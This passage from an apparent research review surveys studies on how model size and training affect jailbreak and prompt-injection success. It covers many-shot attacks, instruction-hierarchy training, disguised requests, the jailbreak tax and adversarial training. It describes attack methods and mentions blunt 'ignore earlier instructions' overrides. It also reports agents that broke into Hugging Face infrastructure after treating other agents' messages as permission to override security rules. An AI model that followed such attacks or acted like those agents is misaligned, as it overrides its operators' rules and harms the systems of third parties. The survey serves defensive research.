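The final refusal example made Llama 3.1 8B only slightly less useful. The model refused 9.2% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests with the example and 9.0% without it. A published method that fine-tunes models against attacks spread over several turns did worse on both safety and usefulness, leaving the many-shot success rate at 25% and raising refusals of the harmless requests to 28%.

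In the same study, without a defence, attacks with 32 examples worked about 10% of the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, much less often than on Llama 3.1 8B. This is only indirect evidence about size, because the commercial models' training also differs, but it shows that a more capable model isn't necessarily an easier target for this attack.

In Anthropic's test of its warning, Anil and colleagues did not measure whether the warning made Claude 2.0 refuse more harmless requests, leaving that to future work. They also did not design their attack to defeat the warning. An attacker who knew about it might write examples in which the assistant sees a similar warning and ignores it, so that ignoring warnings becomes part of the pattern. Developers can try to prevent this by training models to rank instructions by source.

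The test also covered only one model. The bias experiments suggest that larger models would follow the warning more reliably, while the many-shot experiments suggest that larger models would also learn faster from the attacker's examples. It is still unclear which effect is stronger, but researchers could find out fairly easily by testing the same warning on several sizes of one model family.

### Removing the knowledge instead

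Warnings and refusal training both leave the model able to do harm. Developers can also filter dangerous information out of the pretraining text, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models, so that the model lacks the knowledge to do harm. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They removed text related to biological threats from the training data for some of the models.

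The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A less strict version used a second model to keep harmless documents in the last stage of training. The experimenters tested the models with questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. Without a list of possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance, but their general knowledge was unaffected.

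The filtered models also kept substantial protection when O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. This fine-tuning attack is much stronger than a many-shot prompt because it changes the model's weights.

But filtering did not protect against information in the prompt, because the models could still read and use facts they lacked. The experimenters wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with the abstract that answered it. The filtered models then performed well, as the unfiltered model did.

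Circuit breaking, another defence, worked better here. It trains a model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing, and models trained this way had trouble using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave broader protection than either method alone, but every model failed when the attacker both fine-tuned it and supplied the passage.

An attacker who can supply the information a filtered model lacks already has it, which limits what the model adds, though a capable model might still help a novice understand and apply it. Many-shot attacks that use unrelated examples don't supply that information, so they should be much less useful against a filtered model, which doesn't know the answer even if it agrees to give one.

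Filtering can't do the same for most of the behaviours in the many-shot experiments. Insults, deception and discrimination require no rare knowledge, and a developer could hardly remove them from the training data without making the model unable to recognise them. O'Brien and colleagues also tested only one size of model. A larger model might infer more of the missing knowledge from the remaining documents, and would probably make better use of a passage in the prompt.

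## Experiments in which instructions conflict

Researchers can directly test competing objectives, the conflict between a model's instruction-following and its safety training, by giving models of several sizes two conflicting instructions. Two early experiments found that larger models were often worse at following the instruction that was meant to take priority. Later work suggests that those models had never learned which instruction had authority. Training can teach models this fairly well, but not well enough to stop a determined attacker.

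### The Inverse Scaling Prize

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning entries. One tests prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model was only meant to process.

Each prompt begins with an instruction to copy or capitalise the sentences that follow, and not to obey any instructions inside them. Several ordinary sentences come next, each with its correct output. The last sentence contains a command, such as a request to translate a word into Spanish, and the model should copy or capitalise it like the others. The score is the model's loss, the negative log-likelihood of the correct output. In the published example, that output is only the first word of the last sentence.

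McKenzie and colleagues compared models by the amount of computation used to train them, which depends on both model size and the amount of data. The smallest models had a high loss because they couldn't do the copying task at all. The loss fell until training reached about 10²¹ arithmetic operations and then rose again, so performance followed an inverted-U trend. Among the large models, the highest losses came from two series that OpenAI and Anthropic had fine-tuned using human ratings. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models had become good enough at following instructions to obey the inserted command.

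The result fits claim (b), that vulnerability grows with size, but loss can rise with no visible change in behaviour. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that inverse scaling on this task could occur because larger models are more confident in wrong answers. The loss also doesn't show what a model would write instead, so a chatbot that commented on the odd request could score as badly as one that obeyed it. This limitation matters most for Anthropic's chat models, which the experimenters tested without the dialogue format used in their training.

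In another winning task, the prompt told models to copy a sentence that contained a mistake, and larger models corrected the mistake more often than small ones did. So larger models were not simply more obedient to whatever the prompt contained. All of these models are long out of date, and the experiment predates most training on which instructions to prioritize.

### The same conflict in translation

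Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested a more realistic task. They asked six families of models, from 61 million to 175 billion parameters, to translate questions between English and four other languages. In the attack, the text began with an instruction to answer the question instead of translating it.

An output counted as a translation if it ended with a question mark. The usual measure of translation quality, which rewards words and phrases shared with a reference translation, was misleading. In one case, a good translation scored 23 points, while a reply that answered the question instead of translating it scored 39.

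| Models | Worked examples in the prompt | Trend with size under attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and InstructGPT | One | Better, then sharply worse (English to German and French) |
| Llama 2 | None | Worse |
| Llama 2 | One | Better, or a slight dip and then better |
| Llama 2 chat | None or one | A dip and then better |
| T5 and FLAN-T5 | None | No clear trend |

Sun and Miceli-Barone conclude that a single worked example can prevent inverse scaling. This holds for Llama 2, but the GPT-3 prompts also contained an example, and performance still fell at the largest sizes. The Llama 2 trend without an example is doubtful because larger versions did worse even when there was no attack. Also, when asked to translate out of English, the models tended to repeat the English question, which counted as a success.

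Training made a clearer difference. Two later OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, reversed the decline although they were the same size as the largest models in the test. This suggests that size alone did not cause the decline.

The models were also more likely to answer a question, instead of translating it, when it was in English. Under attack, they translated 63% of questions from German into English, but 49% from English into German. Sun and Miceli-Barone think that a question is more distracting in the language a model knows best, which would be another way that a model's ability helps an attacker. However, the two averages cover different sets of models, because T5 and FLAN-T5 translated only from English.

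### Teaching models whose instructions count

In most of these tests, the protected instruction and the attacker's instruction arrived in one block of text. A model that obeys the later instruction may be following a sensible rule, since people often change their minds. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes the ability to satisfy an instruction (instruction-following) from the ability to decide which instruction prevails when two conflict (instruction hierarchy). If larger models improved at following instructions without learning to rank them, they would obey inserted commands more reliably. Better training could then fix the problem without making the models less capable.

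*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes training models to rank instructions by source. It compares existing models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, including programs from strangers. The system message ranks highest, then the user's messages, and text from tools such as web searches ranks lowest. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it or refuse.

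In the training examples with compatible instructions, a request such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish was split into parts, which were placed in messages of different rank. The model learned to answer as it would have answered the whole request. In the examples with conflicting instructions, it was trained to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained without them. Resistance to attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%, and resistance to kinds of attack left out of the training improved by up to 34%. Describing the ranking in the system message, without any training, worked much less well. However, the trained model refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks, and Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still work.

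Their jailbreak results are harder to interpret. Resistance improved by more than 30% even though the training contained no jailbreaks, which they take as a sign that the model had internalised the ranking. But these tests put the jailbreaks in the system message, the most privileged position, where a model that only obeyed the ranking would have been more likely to comply. The training probably also taught the model something else, perhaps a general wariness of text that looks like an attack.

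OpenAI later added a rank for developers, between the system message and the user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the resulting rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions from rank i. Working down from the top rank,

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

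For example, suppose the system message requires English. If the user asks for French, no response can satisfy both instructions, so the formula discards the user's instruction. If the user asks for fewer than 50 words, only short English answers satisfy both. If the user asks for French and fewer than 50 words, the formula, taken literally, would discard both requests, so a useful model has to apply it to one instruction at a time.

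### Training against an attacker that adapts

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on deliberately simple conflicts, such as a system message that bans a word and a user who tries to get the model to write it. A short program checked each answer, which avoided the errors of an AI judge. During training, a second model without safety guardrails wrote the user's message, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it.

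Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their attacks. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks with the original model and 11.7% with the trained one, even though they made more attempts on the trained model (about 52 per task, versus 33 on the original). A monitor that checked the trained model's answers reduced the success rate to 7.1%.

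The training also improved instruction-conditional harmlessness. When the system message contained a safety policy, the trained model behaved unsafely in 0.7% of cases, compared with 6.6% for the original model, and was equally helpful. Its harmlessness became more reliable because it followed privileged instructions better. This is evidence against claim (c), that dependence on instructions makes models vulnerable, at least for models that have learned which instructions to depend on.

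The training had to include harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without them, average robustness was slightly higher, but the model's helpfulness score on safety tests fell from 77% to 61%, because it had learned to refuse too readily. Even with them, the model's ordinary chat answers got slightly worse, and its handling of conflicts between system and developer messages did not improve. When Guo and colleagues trained another model specifically to attack the finished version, the attacker's success rate started low but kept climbing.

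Other researchers have tried different ways to enforce the ranking. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains models to reason about how instructions relate to each other before carrying out the task. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds information about rank to the model's internal representations of the text. This scheme gives system and user instructions the same rank, so it addresses commands hidden in data but not a hostile user.

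Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, found that the conflicts in earlier training data usually involved a constraint, such as a length limit, and never two complete tasks that competed with each other. They wrote 9,544 examples with competing tasks. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user's message inside tags, and the user's message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message.

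Chen and colleagues measured how well models performed when instructions conflicted, as a share of their performance when instructions did not conflict. On realistic tasks unlike those in the training data, training raised this share by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. They did not test attacks designed to defeat the new training.

Recent systems still misjudge which instructions take priority, sometimes with no attacker involved. During an evaluation in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Chen and colleagues report that some of the agents had mistaken messages from other agents for permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

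*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) increased the number of instruction ranks from 6 to 12, and accuracy fell by between 6.8% for Qwen3.5-9B and 24.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The number of conflicts also rose, from none to as many as 11, so the extra ranks may not be the only cause.

### Reasoning from written safety rules

Ranking instructions helps less when a jailbreak contradicts nothing in the prompt and only asks for something the model was trained to refuse. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method for these cases, which OpenAI later used on its gpt-oss models. Developers had usually taught refusal through examples, and models had to infer the rules from them. OpenAI instead taught the rules directly to its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

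OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It puts the relevant safety rules in the system message, collects the model's reasoning and answers, and then deletes the rules from the prompts. Fine-tuning on the remaining text teaches the model to recall and apply the rules when they aren't in the prompt. OpenAI then improves the reasoning with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the rules.

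OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without refusing harmless requests more often. In one example, o1 decoded a disguised request, recognised the trick and refused, so the decoding ability that the attacker relied on also helped it refuse. But o1 differed from the other models in more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deliberative alignment. The blog post *On Deliberative Alignment*, by thezvi, also points out that attackers had designed these jailbreaks for models without it.

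In a later exchange of safety tests with Anthropic, OpenAI (2025) found that resisting jailbreaks and ranking instructions are partly separate skills. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed the system message slightly better than OpenAI's o3 when the user contradicted it, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The system-message comparison somewhat favours Claude because the attacks were written to target OpenAI's models.

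Reasoning didn't always help in these tests. In one jailbreak scenario, the Claude models did better with reasoning switched off. In another test, Claude Opus 4 recognised an attempt to extract a password and concluded that it should return an empty answer, but then revealed the password. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides the task into three steps: identifying the instructions, deciding which ones prevail, and writing a response that complies. Opus 4 failed at the third step.

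### Extra reasoning time as a defence

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini become harder to attack when they reason for longer. In the simplest tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked block of text in which the attacker tried to change the answer. The attacker used either many-shot prompts or attacks that another model revised up to 25 times.

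Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort, but for a fixed amount of effort, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The result was similar for commands planted in web pages. Zaremba and colleagues had not trained the models against any of these attacks.

In one version of the task, the attacker wanted the model to give the correct answer multiplied by 7. As reasoning time increased, the attack succeeded more often at first and then less often. Zaremba and colleagues think that with very little reasoning, the model couldn't carry out the attacker's instruction. The initial rise resembles the Inverse Scaling Prize result, with reasoning time in place of scale, but further reasoning then helped the model keep to the protected instruction.

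Forty human testers also tried to get forbidden content, such as help with illicit behaviour, from o1-preview at five levels of reasoning. They did not know which level they faced. They then tried each successful prompt at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of prompts found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
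| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

The highest level doubled the number of attempts attackers needed, to about 23, which is still not many. On the transferred prompts, there was almost no gain beyond the third level.

Extra reasoning did little against dangerous requests that an attacker could reword to sound innocent. At every level of reasoning, an attacking model found a successful wording within a few tries. Zaremba and colleagues mainly blame ambiguous rules, since the judge counted answers to the innocent versions as successes even though they might not break OpenAI's policy. Many-shot attacks worked less than 5% of the time on the original requests but up to 25% on versions phrased as questions about the past, and longer reasoning showed no clear benefit on those versions.

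Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. One attack persuaded the model to think less, and it worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. In most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because it got stuck in unproductive loops.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds the most robustness to models that are already robust. If so, developers can't rely on extra reasoning to make up for weak safety training.

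### Model size in these experiments

The studies that train models to rank instructions provide little evidence about the effect of model size. Wallace et al. and Guo et al. each trained one model, and Chen et al. trained two of similar size from different families. Zaremba et al. found that the smaller o1 model was more vulnerable to one attack, but the two models may also have been trained differently.

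*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest modern counterpart to the Inverse Scaling Prize task. The experiment used 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer in a data format and to answer in plain prose, with one in the system message and the other in the user's message. Without a conflict, all eight models followed the instructions at least 94% of the time, so the results don't reflect an inability to do the tasks.

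The authority of the system message was scored as the rate at which a model followed a system instruction that conflicted with the user's, minus the rate at which it followed the same instruction when both instructions were in the user's message and this one came first. A score of zero means that putting an instruction in the system message makes no difference, and a negative score means that it makes the model less likely to follow the instruction.

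| Model | Authority of the system message |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models (from E2B to E4B to 31B) followed the system message more often when instructions conflicted, which is the opposite of inverse scaling. The two Llama models scored almost the same despite a ninefold difference in size, and both abandoned the system message in at least 98% of cases when bluntly told to ignore earlier instructions. Gemma 3 27B couldn't benefit from its size here, because its chat format merges the system message into the user message.

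Training could plausibly explain much of this. Balp-Straffon and colleagues note that Gemma 4 31B's results are consistent with stronger training on the ranking, so size alone may not explain even the trend within Gemma 4. They could also predict from Llama 3.1 8B's activations, with 97% accuracy, which instruction it would follow. On a subset of four conflicts, adjusting those activations raised its compliance with the system message from 13% to 53%. The model therefore had internal information about the conflict but usually followed the user's instruction.

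These instructions concerned format and style, so the results may not carry over to harmful requests. Giving the system message more authority would also help an attacker who controls it. To separate the effects of size and training, researchers would need to teach the same ranking of instructions to several sizes of one model family, then attack each with equal effort.

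## Experiments with attacks that only capable models can understand

Some attacks, such as disguised harmful requests, fail on small models because small models can't understand them. Vulnerability to these attacks can therefore grow with model size even if larger models are no more obedient, which is a case of mismatched generalisation. Such growth would support claim (b), that vulnerability grows with size, for these attacks, but not claim (c), that dependence on instructions is the cause, because the attacks can succeed even when there is no safety instruction to override.

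### How understanding affects the success rate

Suppose a model understands a share U of disguised requests and carries out a share C of those it understands. If it can't give harmful help with requests it doesn't understand, then

attack success rate = U × C.

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented model | Understands (U) | Complies once it understands (C) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
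| Small model | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Large model | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Large model with better safety training | 95% | 5% | about 5% |

The attack succeeds more than three times as often on the large model as on the small one, although the large model is much more likely to refuse a request it understands. Better safety training can still make a large model the safest of the three.

Goldstein, La Malfa and colleagues found in *Jailbreaking Large Language Models in Infinitely Many Ways* (2025) that Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters became less safe with size on disguised requests, though they tested only 50 harmful prompts. By contrast, *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) reports that vulnerability to publicly known jailbreak templates fell steeply with size within the Llama and Qwen families. Small models could evidently follow those templates well enough to give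 harmful answers. The direction of the trend therefore seems to depend on the attack, and a result from one kind of attack is weak evidence about another.

### Telling inability from refusal

One way to separate U from C is to test the model on harmless text disguised in the same way. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, tested whether five models could recover the original wording of disguised texts. On the easier disguises, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 71% of harmless texts exactly, but only 46% of harmful instructions. This gap suggests that safety training stopped it in some cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro recovered about 1% of each, so its failure on the harmful texts is not evidence of safety. The models did not have to act on the instructions, so the test doesn't measure how often they would have given harmful help.

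In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on harmful aims that the prompt stated or left the model to infer. With the longest prompts, the models avoided fulfilling 95% of the stated aims but only about 42% of the inferred ones. In a harmless control, the smaller gpt-oss model worked out aims of the same form at least 95% of the time, so an inability to infer the aims doesn't explain the gap.

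The comparison by size was mixed. On inferred aims with no surrounding text, the larger gpt-oss model had a slightly higher safety score than the smaller one (91% against 89%), but with the longest prompts its score was lower (40% against 48%). More reasoning raised the larger model's score on the longest prompts from 12% at low effort to 63% at high effort. The smaller model's written reasoning suggests an explanation, since at low effort it usually pieced the request together without identifying it as harmful.

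Researchers can also check understanding separately for each request. Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, asked models that process text, images and sound to describe each input, and then calculated

conditional attack success rate = harmful responses to understood inputs / all understood inputs.

This estimate of C was lower for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni than for the 3-billion one on all three groups of inputs. It was 18% against 27% for single types of input, such as text alone, and 34% against 38% for combinations of sound, text and pictures. Even this comparison isn't completely fair, because the larger model may understand harder requests that the smaller one misses. A stricter test would include only requests that both models understood.

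In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition of understanding. They gave models 2,902 harmful requests, each with a short first-person video like one from smart glasses. A model counted as understanding a request only if it could identify both the intended action and the harm.

| Outcome | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | Gemini 3 Flash | Muse Spark 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
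| Understood and complied | 24.0% | 33.0% | 35.6% | 9.9% |
| Complied without understanding | 62.6% | 43.6% | 22.1% | 6.0% |
| Understood and refused | 7.2% | 13.9% | 35.1% | 72.9% |
| Refused without understanding | 6.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 11.2% |

The larger Qwen model complied less often overall than the smaller one, and it refused more of the requests it understood, 30% against 23%. It also knowingly complied with more of the requests, 33% against 24%, which on its own could make it look less safe. The figures also show that a model can help with a harmful request without recognising the harm, so the formula U × C works only if "understanding" means being able to do the task.

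### Why a small model's apparent safety can mislead

A small model that misreads a disguised request hasn't refused it, and it may readily help when the same request comes in a form it can read. The misreading therefore doesn't show that the model is unable to give harmful help.

The same problem affects people who write to chatbots in languages the models know poorly. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful requests in English and seven African languages, and labelled each reply as harmful, refused or deflected. A deflected reply neither helped nor refused, often because the model had misunderstood.

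GPT-3.5 was much less safe when requests were in African languages, but its poor understanding of them hid this. It gave harmful replies to 39.9% of the English requests and 38.1% of those in African languages. Its refusals fell from 56.3% to 17.8%, while its deflections rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. Excluding deflections, the share of harmful replies rose from 41% to 68%.

The much newer GPT-5.2 deflected only 7.6% of the requests in African languages and refused 83.1%. Better understanding came with more refusal, so greater ability does not inevitably bring mismatched generalisation. But deflection is an imperfect sign that a model can't understand a request. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of requests even in English, which it surely understood. The automated judge was also less reliable in languages with less training text.

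*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports an automated audit of 200 harmless answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The audit classified only 40% as real refusals and attributed about half to trouble with the language or failure to produce a usable answer. The grading rules in *AfriGuard* (2026) address this by giving no safety credit to answers that are harmless only because they are incoherent or off topic.

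Confused answers can also make a model look more vulnerable than it is. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) scored one group of attacks in two ways. The success rate was 96.0% when any reply without the usual words of refusal counted as a success, and 2.7% when a second model judged whether the reply gave real harmful help. So a confused small model could look very safe or very unsafe, depending on the scoring rule.

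### The jailbreak tax

Understanding also affects how useful an answer is once an attack has worked. A model that spends much of its effort on handling a complicated prompt may answer badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, named this loss and defined it as

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

"The Jailbreak Tax" used mathematics and biology questions with known answers because the quality of real weapons advice is difficult to judge. Models were made to refuse these questions and then jailbroken, and the paper compared their accuracy with that of the original models. It counted only replies that gave an answer, which kept the tax, meaning the drop in accuracy, separate from the attack's success rate.

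The tax varied widely between attacks. The highest tax for Llama 3.1 70B on school mathematics was 91%, which reduced its accuracy from the normal 94% to about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking had almost no tax, but it worked less than 20% of the time on the biology questions. In general, an attack's success rate did not predict its tax.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured the tax on newer models in May 2026. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the strongest, Opus 4.6, with and without maximum reasoning effort. The questions came from five multiple-choice science benchmarks, mostly in biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting for an answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

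The table shows accuracy without and with a jailbreak on two of the benchmarks, and the average relative loss across all five. GPQA Diamond requires the most reasoning, and the biology questions from WMDP mainly test recall.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP biology | Average loss, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 85.5% → 73.8% | 24.3% |
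| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 88.7% → 83.5% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% → 87.3% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 7.7% |

These figures measure how much of their ability models keep under a jailbreak, not how often jailbreaks succeed. The questions were harmless, and most of the 28 attacks don't get past Anthropic's current safeguards. The study therefore can't show that Opus is easier to jailbreak than Haiku.

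One benchmark on planning DNA cloning accounts for most of the remaining loss in the last row. Maximum reasoning raised Opus 4.6's normal accuracy on this benchmark from 75.8% to 97.0%, and its jailbroken accuracy from 62.7% to 73.2%. The tax rose from 17% to 25%, even though the jailbroken model became more useful to an attacker.

### Reasoning, recall and reading the request

To estimate how much reasoning a benchmark needs, Zhu and colleagues measured how much better the models did without a jailbreak when they could reason in writing. The gain was about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and 1 on WMDP. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. A complicated attack may use up capacity that the model needs for multi-step reasoning, but the researchers did not test this explanation. Five benchmarks are also too few to separate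 the effect of reasoning from that of other differences, such as question length.

Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguised the request. Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy even on WMDP, apparently because it often couldn't read the question. In GPQA Diamond transcripts from Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, reading the disguised question successfully correlated strongly with doing the task well (r = 0.793, r² = 0.63). Differences in reading could therefore account statistically for about 63% of the variation in performance.

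We would expect this if a disguised attack needs a capable model to work well. But more capable models are better at both reading and answering, so some correlation would appear even if reading were not the main obstacle. The cost of attacks without a disguise also fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, so the ability to read a disguise can't be the whole explanation.

Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability. For most attacks, the tax was about as high on Llama 3.1 405B as on the 8B version. The studies used different models and attacks and counted failures differently. Zhu and colleagues divided correct answers by all questions, so a refusal or a failure to read the question would add to the tax. Nikolić and colleagues left out replies that gave no answer, which would hide much of a small model's trouble reading the questions. In some of their attacks with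 the highest tax, another model rewrote the prompt. If the rewrite obscured the question, a more capable target might not have been able to recover it.

### More damage after a successful attack

The tax matters most for the third sense of vulnerability, how much damage a model can do once someone has jailbroken it. With maximum reasoning, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 outscored an unattacked Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. The strongest automated attack in the study reduced Opus's performance at this reasoning setting by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues therefore advise developers not to rely on the tax when arguing that a model is safe.

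An attacker's chance of getting a correct answer from an attempt is the attack's success rate times the jailbroken model's accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, that accuracy was 39.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 87.3% for Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning. By this rough calculation, attacks on Opus would have to succeed less than 45% as often as attacks on Haiku to produce fewer correct answers. Better safeguards may well achieve this, since AISI's experts now need much longer to break some models, but the calculation assumes that accuracy on harmless questions carries over to harmful ones.

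Longer tasks may still give defenders some protection. Zhu and colleagues also tested nine of the jailbreaks on a version of Opus 4.6 without harmlessness training, working as a research agent on open-ended biology tasks. The average performance loss was 40%, compared with 8 to 15% for Opus 4.6 on the question-and-answer benchmarks. The result is preliminary because the researchers had to adapt attacks meant for single questions, and a more skilled attacker might adapt them better.

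## Comparisons of many models under many attacks

Anthropic's many-shot experiments suggested that larger models are easier to attack, but these attacks work through in-context learning, which larger models tend to be better at. If size itself weakened a model's defences, larger models should also be easier to attack with meaningless strings of text, role-play or persuasion. Comparisons of many models mostly don't show this. Attack success rates fell with size in some experiments, rose in others and often showed no clear trend, and training usually mattered more than size.

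### Classifiers under attack

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues ran the most controlled of these comparisons in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025), first posted in July 2024. They tested two families of models, Pythia and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Pythia consists of ten research models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same public dataset. The Qwen2.5 models they tested have 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

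In most of the experiments, the models were classifiers that chose between two labels. The six tasks included spotting spam, deciding whether a film review was positive, checking whether two passwords matched, and picking the more harmless of two conversations. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. This avoids two problems of most jailbreak studies. The researchers didn't need a judge to score the responses, and a small model couldn't look safe just because it was incapable, since they counted only the examples a model had classified correctly before the attack.

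All three attacks add a short string of tokens to the text. One tries random strings. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) uses the model's gradients to work out which changes to the string would help most, so the attacker needs access to the weights. BEAST builds the string one token at a time and keeps the most promising candidates. None of the three uses persuasion or gives the model examples to imitate.

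The effect of size depended on the task. On film reviews, GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and against the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the attack worked better on a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than on one with 124 million. On comparing the lengths of two words, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on the harmlessness task, but not on spam.

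Howe and colleagues also attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful requests, and every increase in size made these models more robust. They think this is because the chat versions had received safety training, and larger models learn more from it. That is plausible, but the task also changed from choosing a label to writing an answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

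### What adversarial training costs at each size

To study safety training directly, the researchers used adversarial training, which means attacking a model and then training it on the attacks. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the classifier on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some clean. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

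Larger models were more sample-efficient, meaning that they needed fewer rounds of training to reach a given level of robustness. But they were less compute-efficient, because the computation needed to process each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. If a model with 100 times as many parameters needs a quarter as many rounds, its training still takes about 25 times as much computation. Larger models may also have needed fewer rounds partly because some of them started out more robust. Those models kept their advantage during training, but it did not grow.

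Size helped more when the attack differed from the one used in training. Larger Pythia models trained against strings at the end of the text kept most of their protection when the attacker moved the string to a point 90% of the way through. Smaller models improved more slowly against the moved string, and some stopped improving. When the attacker put the string at the start, training did not reliably protect models of any size.

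### The offence-defence slope

A developer can keep adding rounds of training, and an attacker can keep searching for longer. Howe and colleagues compared the two by measuring how much computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time, and how this grows as the developer spends more on adversarial training. If the points lie on a straight line on a log-log graph, then

A = c × D^s,

where A is the attacker's computation, D is the computation spent on adversarial training, c is a constant for each model, and s is the slope.

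Doubling D multiplies A by 2^s. An attacker who also doubles their computation succeeds as often as before if the slope s is 1, and more often if it is below 1. For example, if s is 0.6, the attacker needs only 52% more computation to keep succeeding 2% of the time. After ten doublings, the defender uses 1,024 times as much computation, while the attacker needs only 64 times as much to maintain that success rate.

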